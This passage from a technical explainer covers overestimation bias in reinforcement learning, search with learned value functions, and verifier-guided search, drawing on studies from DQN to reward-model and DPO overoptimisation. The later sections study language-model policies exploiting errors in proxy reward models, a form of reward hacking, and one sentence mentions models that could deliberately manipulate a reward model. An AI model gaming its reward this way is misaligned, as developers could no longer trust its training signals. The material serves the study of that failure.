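The highest estimate is 1 point too high in C, 1.9 points in B and 2.71 points in A. Of the 2.71 points, 0.81 came from C, 0.9 from B and 1 from A itself. In a longer chain of rooms, the excess would approach 10 points, where discounting removes as much as each new error adds. In general, if each maximum adds an error of b, the total approaches b/(1 − γ), which is 100b at the common setting of γ = 0.99.

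Suppose room A also has an exit that the robot knows is worth exactly 9 points. The exit is better than the route through B and C, but the robot estimates that route at 10.81 points and takes it instead. If the robot also overestimated the exit by 2.71 points, it would choose correctly.

The robot can correct some of its errors by acting on them. When it goes through the overrated door in C, it receives 10 points, and training lowers the estimate of 11. Further training then lowers the estimates for B and A, which the error had raised. With a neural network, though, training on some states also shifts the estimates for others, so new errors keep appearing. An agent that learns only from recorded experience can't try the door to check its estimate.

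### The bias in a single update

Thrun and Schwartz first analysed the problem in 1993. In their calculation, which van Hasselt and colleagues restate, all m actions in the next state have the same true value, and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of

ε(m − 1)/(m + 1)

The m errors divide the range from −ε to ε into m + 1 gaps with an average length of 2ε/(m + 1). The largest error is on average one gap below ε, so the average overestimate is a third of ε with two actions and 0.82ε with ten. The training target includes γ times this overestimate. If every state had ten equally good actions and every update introduced new errors, the highest estimates would settle about 82ε too high for γ = 0.99.

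The lower limit from the previous section, √(C/(m − 1)) for an average squared error of C, seems to show the opposite trend, because it falls as the number of actions, m, rises. With C = 1, it is 0.33 for ten actions and 0.10 for 100.

The limit describes the arrangement of errors that inflates the maximum least. With 100 actions, that arrangement overestimates 99 of them by 0.10 and underestimates the last by 9.95. The one large underestimate accounts for nearly all of C but does not affect the maximum. The upward error that balances it is spread across the other 99 actions, so each is overestimated only slightly. Errors seldom fall this way, and the typical overestimate rises with the number of actions.

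### Overestimates in Atari games

Van Hasselt and colleagues also measured the bias in DQN, a Q-learning agent known for playing Atari games at about human level. Its neural network takes the last four frames of the screen and outputs one value estimate per action. They averaged the highest estimate over the states the agent visited during evaluation. They then ran the best policy the agent had learned and calculated the discounted reward it collected from each state onward.

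DQN overestimated values in all 49 games tested, by varying amounts. The games involve almost no chance, so noisy rewards could not have been the cause. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew so large that plotting them required a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. In Pong, DQN slightly overestimated values but still played perfectly.

The same paper tested a remedy called Double DQN. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. When each game began from a position that a human expert had reached, the median rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. The researchers kept the settings chosen for DQN, so better tuning can't explain these gains. In the first test, scores rose in 30 games, fell in 18, and stayed at zero in Montezuma's Revenge. The score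 for Road Runner rose from 233% to 617%, while the score for Centipede fell from 63% to 21%.

These results are from 2016, and both agents play much worse than today's best ones. The results are still direct evidence that Q-learning's bias is large in practice and that reducing it usually improves play.

### One estimate to choose, another to evaluate

Double DQN adapts Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt proposed in 2010. In Double Q-learning, the agent learns two Q functions from different parts of its experience. It uses one to pick the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, and the other to estimate that action's value for the training target. If the first function overrates an action by chance, the second is not especially likely to overrate it too.

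Choosing an action with one learned value function and evaluating it with a second removes the overestimation bias completely when all the actions have the same true value and the two functions' errors are independent. When the true values differ, this method replaces the overestimate with an underestimate. The second function gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen action's value, but the first sometimes chooses an inferior action. The target is therefore lower on average than the best action's value, by exactly the expected regret of the first function's choice.

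In the earlier example with three options worth −1, 0 and 1, ordinary Q-learning would set its target 0.22 too high on average, which is how far the highest estimate exceeded the best true value. Double Q-learning would set it 0.32 too low on average, which is the expected regret. With three equal options, ordinary Q-learning's target would be 0.85 too high on average, and Double Q-learning's would be unbiased.

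Double DQN avoids training a second network by using the older copy of the network that DQN already keeps to provide stable targets and refreshes every 10,000 steps. The current network chooses the action, and the older copy evaluates it. The two networks are not independent, and immediately after each refresh they are identical, so the method is briefly the same as ordinary Q-learning.

### Actors and critics

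A robot with motors in its joints can't compare all its possible actions, because each motor accepts a continuous range of settings. Actor-critic methods instead train a second network, the actor, to output an action that the Q function, or critic, rates highly. Training the actor is a search by gradient ascent. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that this search also leads to overestimates under some basic assumptions.

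An experiment with a simulated one-legged hopper suggests that much of the error in the critic's estimates comes from the actor's search for high-valued actions. Fujimoto and his co-authors computed the critic's targets from a fast-changing copy of the critic, which makes training less stable. The estimates still converged when the actor was fixed, but diverged when it kept learning from the critic. If the critic overestimates the value of a bad action, the actor learns to take that action, and the inflated value then enters the critic's next targets.

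Double DQN's remedy did little to reduce overestimation in actor-critic training, because the actor changes slowly and so the current critic and its older copy make nearly the same errors. Training two separate actor-critic pairs worked better, but the critics still overestimated values because they learned from the same stored experience and used each other's estimates as targets.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained two critics and used the lower of their two estimates in every target, a method they named clipped Double Q-learning. The lower estimate can't exceed the one an ordinary critic would have given, so clipping never adds to the overestimate. It also penalises disagreement between the critics. If two independent estimates are normally distributed with the same mean and standard deviation, the lower one averages 0.56 standard deviations below that mean, so actions with more uncertain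 values look worse.

Clipping can make value estimates too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues consider this much less harmful than overestimation. Training pushes the actor towards actions with high estimates and away from those with low ones, so it propagates overestimates but not underestimates.

The full algorithm, TD3, also updates the actor less often and smooths the critic's estimates over similar actions. Removing only the clipping cut the average return from 4,185 to 850 for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, from 3,305 to 1,837 for the hopper, and from 4,565 to 2,579 for a two-legged walker. For a fourth robot, HalfCheetah, the return rose slightly without clipping, from 9,533 to 9,793.

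### When underestimates do harm

Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-Learning*, extended the idea to any number of Q functions. For each action the agent takes the lowest of N estimates, and then it picks the action for which this lowest estimate is highest. They also extended the calculation of Thrun and Schwartz to this case. For m equal actions, the bias before discounting is

ε(1 − 2t), where t = m! / [(1 + 1/N)(2 + 1/N) … (m + 1/N)]

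With N = 1 this reduces to the original formula. With ten actions it gives:

| Q functions (N) | Average bias |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.82ε |
| 2 | +0.46ε |
| 3 | +0.19ε |
| 4 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.50ε |

Four functions almost exactly cancel the bias when there are ten actions, but two functions already push it slightly below zero when there are two actions, so the right number of functions depends on the problem. The table also holds ε fixed, but if the functions share a limited amount of experience, each one learns from less of it and makes larger errors.

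Lan and colleagues built a small test in which either overestimation or underestimation could help. From the starting state, one action ends the game with no reward. The other leads to a state with eight actions, each giving a very noisy reward. When the average reward was slightly positive, ordinary Q-learning found the right choice fastest, because overestimating the noisy state encouraged the agent to explore it, while Double Q-learning settled on a poor policy. When the average was slightly negative, every method eventually found the right choice, and Double Q-learning was quickest.

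*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows how an agent can get stuck on low estimates. In its example, the agent starts in a state where it can stay for a reward of 1.1 per step or leave for a second state. Leaving gives a reward of 1, as does every step after that. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. Each estimate has an error spread evenly between −1 and 1.

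If the agent values the starting state at 110, staying looks better by 10 points, and errors of this size can't change its choice. But if it values the starting state at 100.16, staying has a target of 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16, or 100.26, while leaving has a target of 100. The difference is so small that the errors make the agent choose wrongly 38% of the time. A policy that chooses wrongly that often is in fact worth 100.16, so Double Q-learning's updates leave the estimate unchanged on average.

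The estimate in this trap is correct for the way the agent behaves. Double Q-learning has removed the overestimate, but the errors still lead the agent to choose poorly, and those choices keep the estimate low. Ren and colleagues show that clipped Double Q-learning has the same problem in a slightly different example.

Ordinary Q-learning would not do better here. On the same assumptions, its estimates settle at about 133.5 for the starting state and 133.3 for the second state. The second state has two equal actions, so its maximum is too high by a third of a point at every update, which adds up to 33 points over time. The starting state's estimate is inflated less, so the real advantage of staying almost disappears from the estimates. The agent would again choose correctly only about 60% of the time. With Double Q-learning, the correct solution is at least one of the points where the estimates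 can settle.

*Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022), a small preliminary study, measured overestimation and underestimation on CartPole, a pole-balancing task. With γ = 0.999, the best possible value of the starting state is about 181. A deep Q-learning agent overestimated it by 1,459, and a Double Q-learning agent underestimated it by 132. With γ = 0.97, the deep Q-learning agent overestimated by only 3.5 and performed as well as the others. The formula b/(1 − γ) predicts a sharp drop, because it multiplies each error by 1,000 when γ = 0.999 and by 33 when γ = 0.97. However, a lower γ also gives distant rewards less weight, which would hurt performance in tasks that need long-term planning.

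### Tree search with a trained Atari agent

So far, taking the maximum has caused problems during training. An agent can also search just before it acts, by looking several moves ahead and using its Q function to evaluate the positions it reaches. This should improve its choice, because looking ahead adds new information.

*Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021) tested this with trained copies of Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. The search ran the game's own emulator through every sequence of actions up to a given length, or depth. It scored each sequence by the sum of its real rewards plus the discounted Q estimate at the end, then took the first action of the highest-scoring sequence. The emulator predicts the game exactly, so the Q function was the only source of error.

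The agents often scored lower with search than without it, and sometimes no better than random play. The drop was largest when the search looked only one move ahead. In one frame of Breakout, the ball was falling and the agent had to move left. The trained agent's own estimates were highest for left, but when the search examined the four possible next states, the state after moving left had the lowest estimates, and the search moved the agent right.

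The trained agent nearly always moved left in such positions, so it had often seen what followed. It had rarely seen the states that followed the other actions, and it overrated them. Hallak and colleagues measured how much the Q function's estimates at successive steps disagreed. The average disagreement was 1.5 times as large for the agent's unusual actions as for its usual ones in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite. With a one-move search, the agent chose the same action as it did without search in only 18% of Breakout states and 2% of Frostbite states.

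This is the winner's curse with errors of unequal size. Suppose all the next states have the same true value, and each estimate has an independent normal error. The agent's usual action leads to only one of these states, so taking a maximum doesn't inflate its estimate. In Frostbite, which has 18 actions, the other 17 lead to states whose estimates have larger errors, with standard deviation σₑ. The highest of those 17 estimates is too high by 1.79σₑ on average. Breakout has only three other actions, so the highest of their estimates is too high by 0.85σₑ on average. Frostbite was also the game where search did the most damage.

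For deeper searches, let A be the number of actions, d the depth, and σₒ the smaller standard deviation that applies after the usual action. Hallak and colleagues estimate the unfair advantage of the unusual actions as γᵈ times

√(2 ln A) × (σₑ√d − σₒ√(d − 1)) − (σₑ − σₒ)/2

The first part is the familiar σ√(2 ln n), with about Aᵈ end states behind the unusual actions and Aᵈ⁻¹ behind the usual one.

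Their correction subtracts this advantage only from sequences that begin with an unusual action, so it can change the ranking. The search estimates the two standard deviations by comparing the Q function's estimate for each action with the estimate from looking one move further. The researchers also multiplied the penalty by a constant, which they tuned to improve the results.

In tests on five games, the corrected search beat plain search at every depth in four of them, and the two did about equally well in Asteroids. Scores rose with search depth. At a depth of four, the corrected search more than doubled the original agents' scores, and in BeamRider it raised them about fivefold.

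Hallak and colleagues expect the bias to matter less in deeper searches because discounting shrinks the estimated part of each total. But discounting can't explain much at the depths they tested, since with γ = 0.99 the factor γᵈ falls only from 0.99 to 0.96 as depth increases from one move to four. The real rewards that a deeper search collects are probably more important.

### Search with an accurate learned model

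Most agents have no perfect emulator, so they must learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. Researchers have usually blamed this model when search performs poorly, because small prediction errors build up over many steps. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) argues that the value function is often a bigger problem.

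Researchers compared two algorithms that control simulated robots, TD-MPC2 and MR.Q. TD-MPC2 chooses each action by search. It generates 512 sequences of three actions, and its dynamics model predicts the rewards along each one. The search adds the value function's estimate for the final state, keeps the 64 best sequences and generates new ones around them. After six rounds, the robot carries out the first action of a high-scoring sequence, and the search starts again. MR.Q uses a policy network to choose its actions, without search. It also learns to predict the next state, but only to learn useful features.

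Chang and her co-authors added TD-MPC2's search procedure to MR.Q and tested it on 17 tasks. Search lowered the score on 16 of them. On a task where a humanoid must stand up, the score fell from 868 out of 1,000 to 111. A two-legged walker's score fell from 6,039 to 169. The same procedure helped TD-MPC2 on 12 of the 17 tasks.

An inaccurate dynamics model is not a plausible reason for MR.Q's collapse. MR.Q's three-step predictions had a smaller error than TD-MPC2's on 13 of the 17 tasks, although the comparison is rough because each algorithm trained on data it had collected itself.

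Chang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the actions the robot takes and the actions the value function has to evaluate. MR.Q computes its training target with the action that the policy network would take in the next state. Without search, the robot takes roughly that action, and the real rewards it receives reduce any overestimate. The robot usually takes a different action when it uses search. The policy network keeps moving towards actions that the value function rates highly, but the robot seldom tries them, so their inflated values go into the next targets uncorrected. Using search to compute the targets as well would remove the mismatch, but it would require 256 extra searches for every training update.

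To measure the overestimate, the researchers took 50 state-action pairs from the path of each fully trained agent. They reset the simulator to each state, carried out the action, and let the agent continue until the episode ended. They repeated this 100 times per pair and compared the average discounted reward with the value function's estimate.

Adding search to MR.Q produced overestimates on nearly every task. The overestimate was smallest on Ant, the one task where search had helped. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but its overestimates were high on the five tasks where search hurt its performance. This link between overestimation and search doing worse is a correlation across a limited set of tasks. A stronger test is to reduce the overestimates and check whether search then helps.

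### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

The corrected algorithm, MRS.Q, trains ten value functions instead of MR.Q's two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates both in the training targets and when the search scores the end of a sequence. An action's score is then too high only if all ten functions overrate it. TD-MPC2 has five value functions, but it uses the lower estimate from a random pair in training and an average during search.

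Chang and colleagues ran the algorithms on more than 50 tasks from Gym, the DeepMind Control Suite and HumanoidBench. They tested HumanoidBench's humanoid robot with and without hands. In the table, a Gym score of 1 equals TD3's performance, and the other scores are in thousands of points.

| Algorithm | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q (no search) | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
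| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Reducing MRS.Q's ten value functions to two, with the rest of the method unchanged, lowered its score by 0.63 on Gym, 0.18 on HumanoidBench without hands and 0.40 with hands, but only 0.04 on the Control Suite. Twenty functions did about as well as ten. Searching with the average of the ten estimates instead of the minimum, while still using the minimum for training targets, lowered the Gym score by 0.33.

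These results support the explanation, but they don't show that overestimation is the only problem. Using the minimum of ten value functions in TD-MPC2 raised its Gym score by only 0.07, with a confidence interval that includes zero. TD-MPC2 remained far behind MRS.Q, so other differences between the two algorithms must matter a good deal.

Other researchers have addressed the same mismatch by training the policy network to imitate the actions that search selects. Chang and colleagues object that these actions change quickly during training, which makes them an unstable target. BMPC, which takes this approach, still had the best score on the Control Suite, at 0.86, but scored only 0.54 on Gym.

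### Where search helps

Search clearly helped on HumanoidBench, especially with hands, where the robot has many more joints to control. Even without the correction, search raised MR.Q's score there from 0.31 to 0.38, and MRS.Q reached 0.58. On Gym, MRS.Q scored higher than MR.Q without search, but the difference was within measurement uncertainty. On the Control Suite, it scored slightly lower. Search also slowed training. A HalfCheetah run took 53 hours with MRS.Q and 10 hours with MR.Q, and the ten value functions accounted for only a small part of the increase.

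Training with search from the start can also prevent the problem. Hallak and colleagues trained new Atari agents that used tree search for every move. These agents needed no correction, because their value function had learned about the states that the search tended to visit. In Asteroids, the score after two days of training rose from 2,093 with a one-move search to 17,929 with a four-move search. In Space Invaders, it rose from 675 to 2,550. The programs that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess also combined search with training on the games that the search produced.

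MRS.Q also trains with search, but its targets depend on a policy network whose choices the search overrides. Using search during training matters less than whether the agent's experience tests the particular estimates used in the training targets and the search.

A search can also fail when every estimate is right. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one action out of ten leads forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. The search has a perfect model and perfect values, but it samples its action sequences at random. If it samples 1,000 sequences of three actions, it has a 63% chance of finding one that avoids the dead end. With 1,000 sequences of ten actions, the chance is one in ten million. An agent that took the action with the highest value at each step would always avoid the dead end.

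Overestimation doesn't cause this failure, and pessimism can't fix it. The failure is one reason TD-MPC2 and MRS.Q look only three steps ahead and use the value function to estimate the return from later steps. Taking the lowest of ten estimates therefore improved results in short searches, but it hasn't been tested in longer ones.

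## Measurements on language models searched with reward models and verifiers

In Atari games and robot simulators, researchers can measure an overestimate by letting the agent play on and adding up its rewards. The true value of an essay or a summary depends instead on what people think of it, and detecting a small bias takes a very large number of human judgements. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided collecting so many judgements by replacing the human judges with a large model.

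### A gold model in place of people

Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project. Its score counts as the true value V. The researchers generated pairs of answers to the same prompts, marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A proxy's score is the estimate U.

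The researchers then optimised answers against each proxy, by best-of-N or by training the policy with reinforcement learning. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters. They shifted each reward model's scores so that the original policy's answers averaged zero, and measured gold scores in standard deviations. The disappointment is the proxy score of the selected answers minus their gold score.

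One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for a single prompt are erratic, and on this one the gold score later recovered. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose smoothly to a peak and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

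### Where the curves peak

Gao and colleagues plotted the average gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N they fitted the curve

V = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning

V = d(α − β ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, with different values for the two methods. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty strength, which an earlier section also called β.

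The best-of-N curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mislabels this distance as the maximum score.) At twice that distance, the gold score is back to zero, its value before any selection.

With the invented values α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 0.8, when d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which results from picking the best of about 150 answers. Halving β doubles the peak score to 1.6 and moves the peak to d = 4, or 16 nats, which would require picking the best of about 24 million answers.

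The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βd. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They found both formulas by trying out different shapes on the data, but they chose the best-of-N formula using only results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

If true values and errors are independent and normal, best-of-N raises the average estimate roughly in proportion to d, and a fixed share of the increase is true value. True value would then rise with d in a roughly straight line, which explains part of the curve's shape but not the downward bend that β measures. Gao and colleagues attribute the bend mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep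 giving longer answers higher scores even when they are already far too long.

They also used the reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels during training. Suppose developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

k × (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

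The last term is the gain from retraining, which reduces only the damage that β measures. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it must fail for large k because the formula breaks down at short distances.

### The effects of size, data and a KL penalty

Larger proxies had a smaller β with both methods, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. Both constants changed smoothly with the number of parameters, except that α was nearly the same for every proxy in reinforcement learning.

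More training data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same 2,000 four times didn't. Weak evidence suggested that proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size.

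Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same disappointment, so the larger policy did not seem to reach the proxy's errors sooner. It started with a higher gold score and gained less. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The usual KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between gold score and KL divergence in these experiments. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve. A stronger penalty only made training settle at an earlier point, which an unpenalised run could have reached by stopping early. At a given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the disappointment was larger.

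A likely reason is that the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so it penalises real improvements and exploited errors alike. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. Their algorithm also limits how much the policy can change in each update, which restrains the policy even without an explicit penalty.

Best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores instead of equal KL divergence. Reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first, but it eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-N.

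### What a gold model cannot show

These results come from experiments in 2022 on GPT-3-generation models. They measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from people. The riddle also provides an example of this second gap. The best of 30,000 answers was a sentence about potholes letting in water and damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than its 0.48 for "A sponge".

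The gold model and the proxies also had the same architecture, so they may share errors. A proxy's scores could then match the gold model's more closely than the scores of a reward model of the same size match people's judgements, and optimisation could go wrong sooner when the target is real human preferences. Gao and colleagues list this correlation among the reasons their results might not carry over. They saw similar-looking curves in a second setting, in which a model answers questions using web pages. They also caution against extrapolating to models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which their models could not do.

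### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best-known way to do this is direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the derivation. With a KL penalty of strength τ, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability p(y) of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(U/τ). If q(y) is the new probability, then

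U(y) = τ ln(q(y)/p(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers. Developers can therefore adjust q until these ratios fit the human comparisons. The finished policy contains an implicit value model, which assigns an answer a high value if training raised its probability.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether overoptimisation still occurs with these algorithms. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, each at seven penalty strengths. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

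With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. Under weak penalties, the models did best after seeing only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly deteriorated.

Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape used for best-of-N, fitted them about as well. The rise and fall in win rate is therefore better established than either formula. GPT-4's verdicts are also a proxy for human judgement, though a different one from the 2022 gold model.

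Larger policies overoptimised less here, whereas policy size had made little difference in the 2022 experiments. The two results are compatible because in DPO the same network is both the policy and the value model. A larger policy is therefore also a larger value model, and larger value models had helped in 2022.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to answers whose probabilities the comparisons don't determine. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two judgements, one preferring the first answer to the second and the other the reverse. If the original policy gave these two answers equal probability, training requires only that their probabilities stay equal. A policy that gives each of them half the probability meets this requirement, but so does one that gives nearly all the probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged. In a small artificial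 task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

This differs from the usual winner's curse because the training doesn't involve drawing new answers and keeping those with the highest estimates. The cause is similar to that in the ridge regression example, where the data left a weight undetermined and the fitting procedure set it. Accuracy was again a poor guide, since for DPO and SLiC, how well the implicit value model predicted the human comparisons had little or no relation to the win rate.

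### Beam search guided by a verifier

Language models can also search while they write. In step-by-step beam search, the model proposes several next steps for each partial solution, a verifier scores them, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions. This repeats until the solutions are complete. It saves computation if the verifier detects mistakes early, but the search cannot recover a correct partial solution once it has discarded it.

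*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with writing complete solutions independently. It tests two language models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on two sets of problems, GSM8K (school mathematics) and the harder MATH. One type of verifier, an outcome value model, estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and the other, a process reward model, estimates whether the latest step is correct.

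They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. On GSM8K with the process reward model, beam search led by more than 20 points when each method produced one finished solution. It was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH at 32 solutions, it trailed by about 20 points with the outcome value model and nearly 30 with the process reward model. Beam search trailed in these cases even though it generated eight candidates for every surviving path at each step.

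Coverage still rose with more surviving paths, though more slowly than with independent solutions. But when the researchers kept eight surviving paths and generated more candidates for each step, coverage stopped improving and sometimes fell.

To find out where the search went wrong, the researchers completed each partial solution several times and counted it as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the outcome value model, the language model had produced valid partial solutions, but the search discarded them all at some step. In the rest, the language model had at some step produced no valid partial solution.

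They also examined the first step alone, with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had at least one valid first step, but the verifier kept a valid one only slightly more often, and sometimes less often. The deficit was generally larger on harder problems. With the outcome value model at 32 solutions, it was 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and 24 on the hardest. When they left the hardest level out of the training data, the deficit on that level grew to 33 points.

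Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, found a similar dependence on training data with newer models. They used a process reward model trained on MATH problems and increased the number of surviving paths and the number of candidates per path together, from one to eight. On MATH, beam search remained competitive with other methods. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, its performance began to decline at about five paths. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, the version that scored steps for correctness began to decline at about three. These turning points are approximate because each curve used only 100 problems.

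### Does noise alone explain the decline?

Fadeeva and colleagues cite a theory of this decline by Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. Dalal and Hallak had also worked on the Atari tree-search study. Their new model has n candidates, one correct and the rest wrong. The correct one is better by Δ, and every score has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. The highest-scoring wrong candidate gains about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from its error, while the correct one gains nothing on average. The two are level when

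n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²)

Dalal and colleagues call this the maximum useful pool size and expect searching more candidates than this to lower accuracy. It is 16 candidates when Δ = 2.33σ. Halving σ raises it to about 52,000, so they recommend improving the verifier before widening the search.

The formula shows how much precision matters, but not the point at which search becomes harmful. With 16 candidates and Δ = 2.33σ, the correct one has the highest score 70% of the time, while a random choice would find it 6% of the time. The formula also exaggerates the advantage of the wrong candidates, which is 1.74σ in a pool this small. An earlier section showed that independent errors can't make a search worse than a random choice, so if beam search scores below a single unselected solution, its errors must depend on whether the solution is correct.

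Dalal and colleagues compared two ways of scoring steps on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. One was a process reward model trained on mathematics. The other was perplexity, which is lower when the language model assigns higher probability to its own text, and the search favoured text with low perplexity. With a beam width of k, the search keeps k paths and generates k candidates for each. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

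| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

All three language models scored highest at the widest setting when search used the process reward model, and Mistral gained 8.9 points. Search with perplexity did not improve Qwen's score and may have lowered Llama's and Mistral's. These declines are uncertain because the standard errors at width 4 were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral. If they are real, a plausible explanation is that predictable text is sometimes systematically wrong.

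The results agree with the theory's general claim that a better scorer supports a wider search, but they don't test the formula, because the researchers did not measure Δ or σ. The researchers also did not find the width at which the process reward model stops helping, since one run at width 4 on a single subject took about a week on one processor.

They also examined 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly without search and wrongly with it, and found that the wrong answers consistently had the higher scores. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a search that selects for high scores will usually end with a higher score than a single sample, whether or not its answer is right. The top two candidates were nearly tied in 44% of selections, which is more useful evidence because tiny errors could decide between them.

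### Overestimated answers and lost variety

Beam search can fail because a wrong answer scores higher than a right one that is still available, or because the surviving paths all come from the same mistaken beginning, so that no right answer is left. Better scoring at the end would solve only the first problem.

When best-of-N draws more answers, the larger pool still contains every answer from the smaller one, so any decline in quality comes from scoring errors, not lost variety. This applies to the decline that Gao and colleagues measured with best-of-N and to those in the answer pools that Gui and colleagues studied. In reinforcement learning, a policy's answers may become more alike, but that alone would not lower their average gold score.

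Yu and colleagues' coverage figures count a problem as solved if any of the finished solutions is right. They therefore measure only the loss of good paths, and can't show whether a final answer was overestimated, because no final answer has to be chosen. They also don't show why the good paths were lost. The verifier may have scored individual wrong steps too highly, or it may have filled the beam with near-copies of one path.

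One of their further tests suggests that variety matters. They replaced strict selection with a random draw that favoured higher scores. On problems from levels missing from the training data, a draw that almost ignored the scores kept a valid path about 11 percentage points more often than strict selection did. The verifier's top choices on these problems therefore lacked accuracy, variety or both.

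Dalal and colleagues report only final accuracy, which combines both causes. Fadeeva and colleagues' main results allow a partial separation, because they used beam search in two ways. One took the highest-scoring of five surviving solutions, and the other took the most common answer among the five. Accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, in percent, was:

| Method | MATH | OlympiadBench | ScienceQA | CommonsenseQA | Knights & Knaves |
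|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no search | 70.6 | 33.6 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 44.2 |
| Vote among 25 independent solutions | 76.5 | 38.7 | 63.4 | 46.6 | 56.0 |
| Beam search, highest score | 77.4 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.1 | 38.0 |
| Beam search, vote | 78.4 | 41.1 | 62.1 | 46.7 | 56.6 |

On the last three sets, taking the highest-scoring solution was worse than not searching. A vote among the solutions that survived the search did about as well as a vote among 25 independent solutions, which took somewhat less text to generate. Right answers had therefore often survived, but wrong answers scored higher. At this budget, overestimated answers account for most of the failure. The comparison doesn't show whether they also cause the decline as the search widens.

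The scores in the table multiply the verifier's estimates that each step is correct. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a step can be correct but make no progress towards a solution, for example if it only restates the problem. When they instead scored partial solutions by the estimated chance of eventual success, choosing the highest score gave 64.8% on ScienceQA and beat a single unselected solution on all five sets. Much of the error therefore came from estimating the correctness of steps instead of the chance of success, and more training data of the same kind would not remove it.

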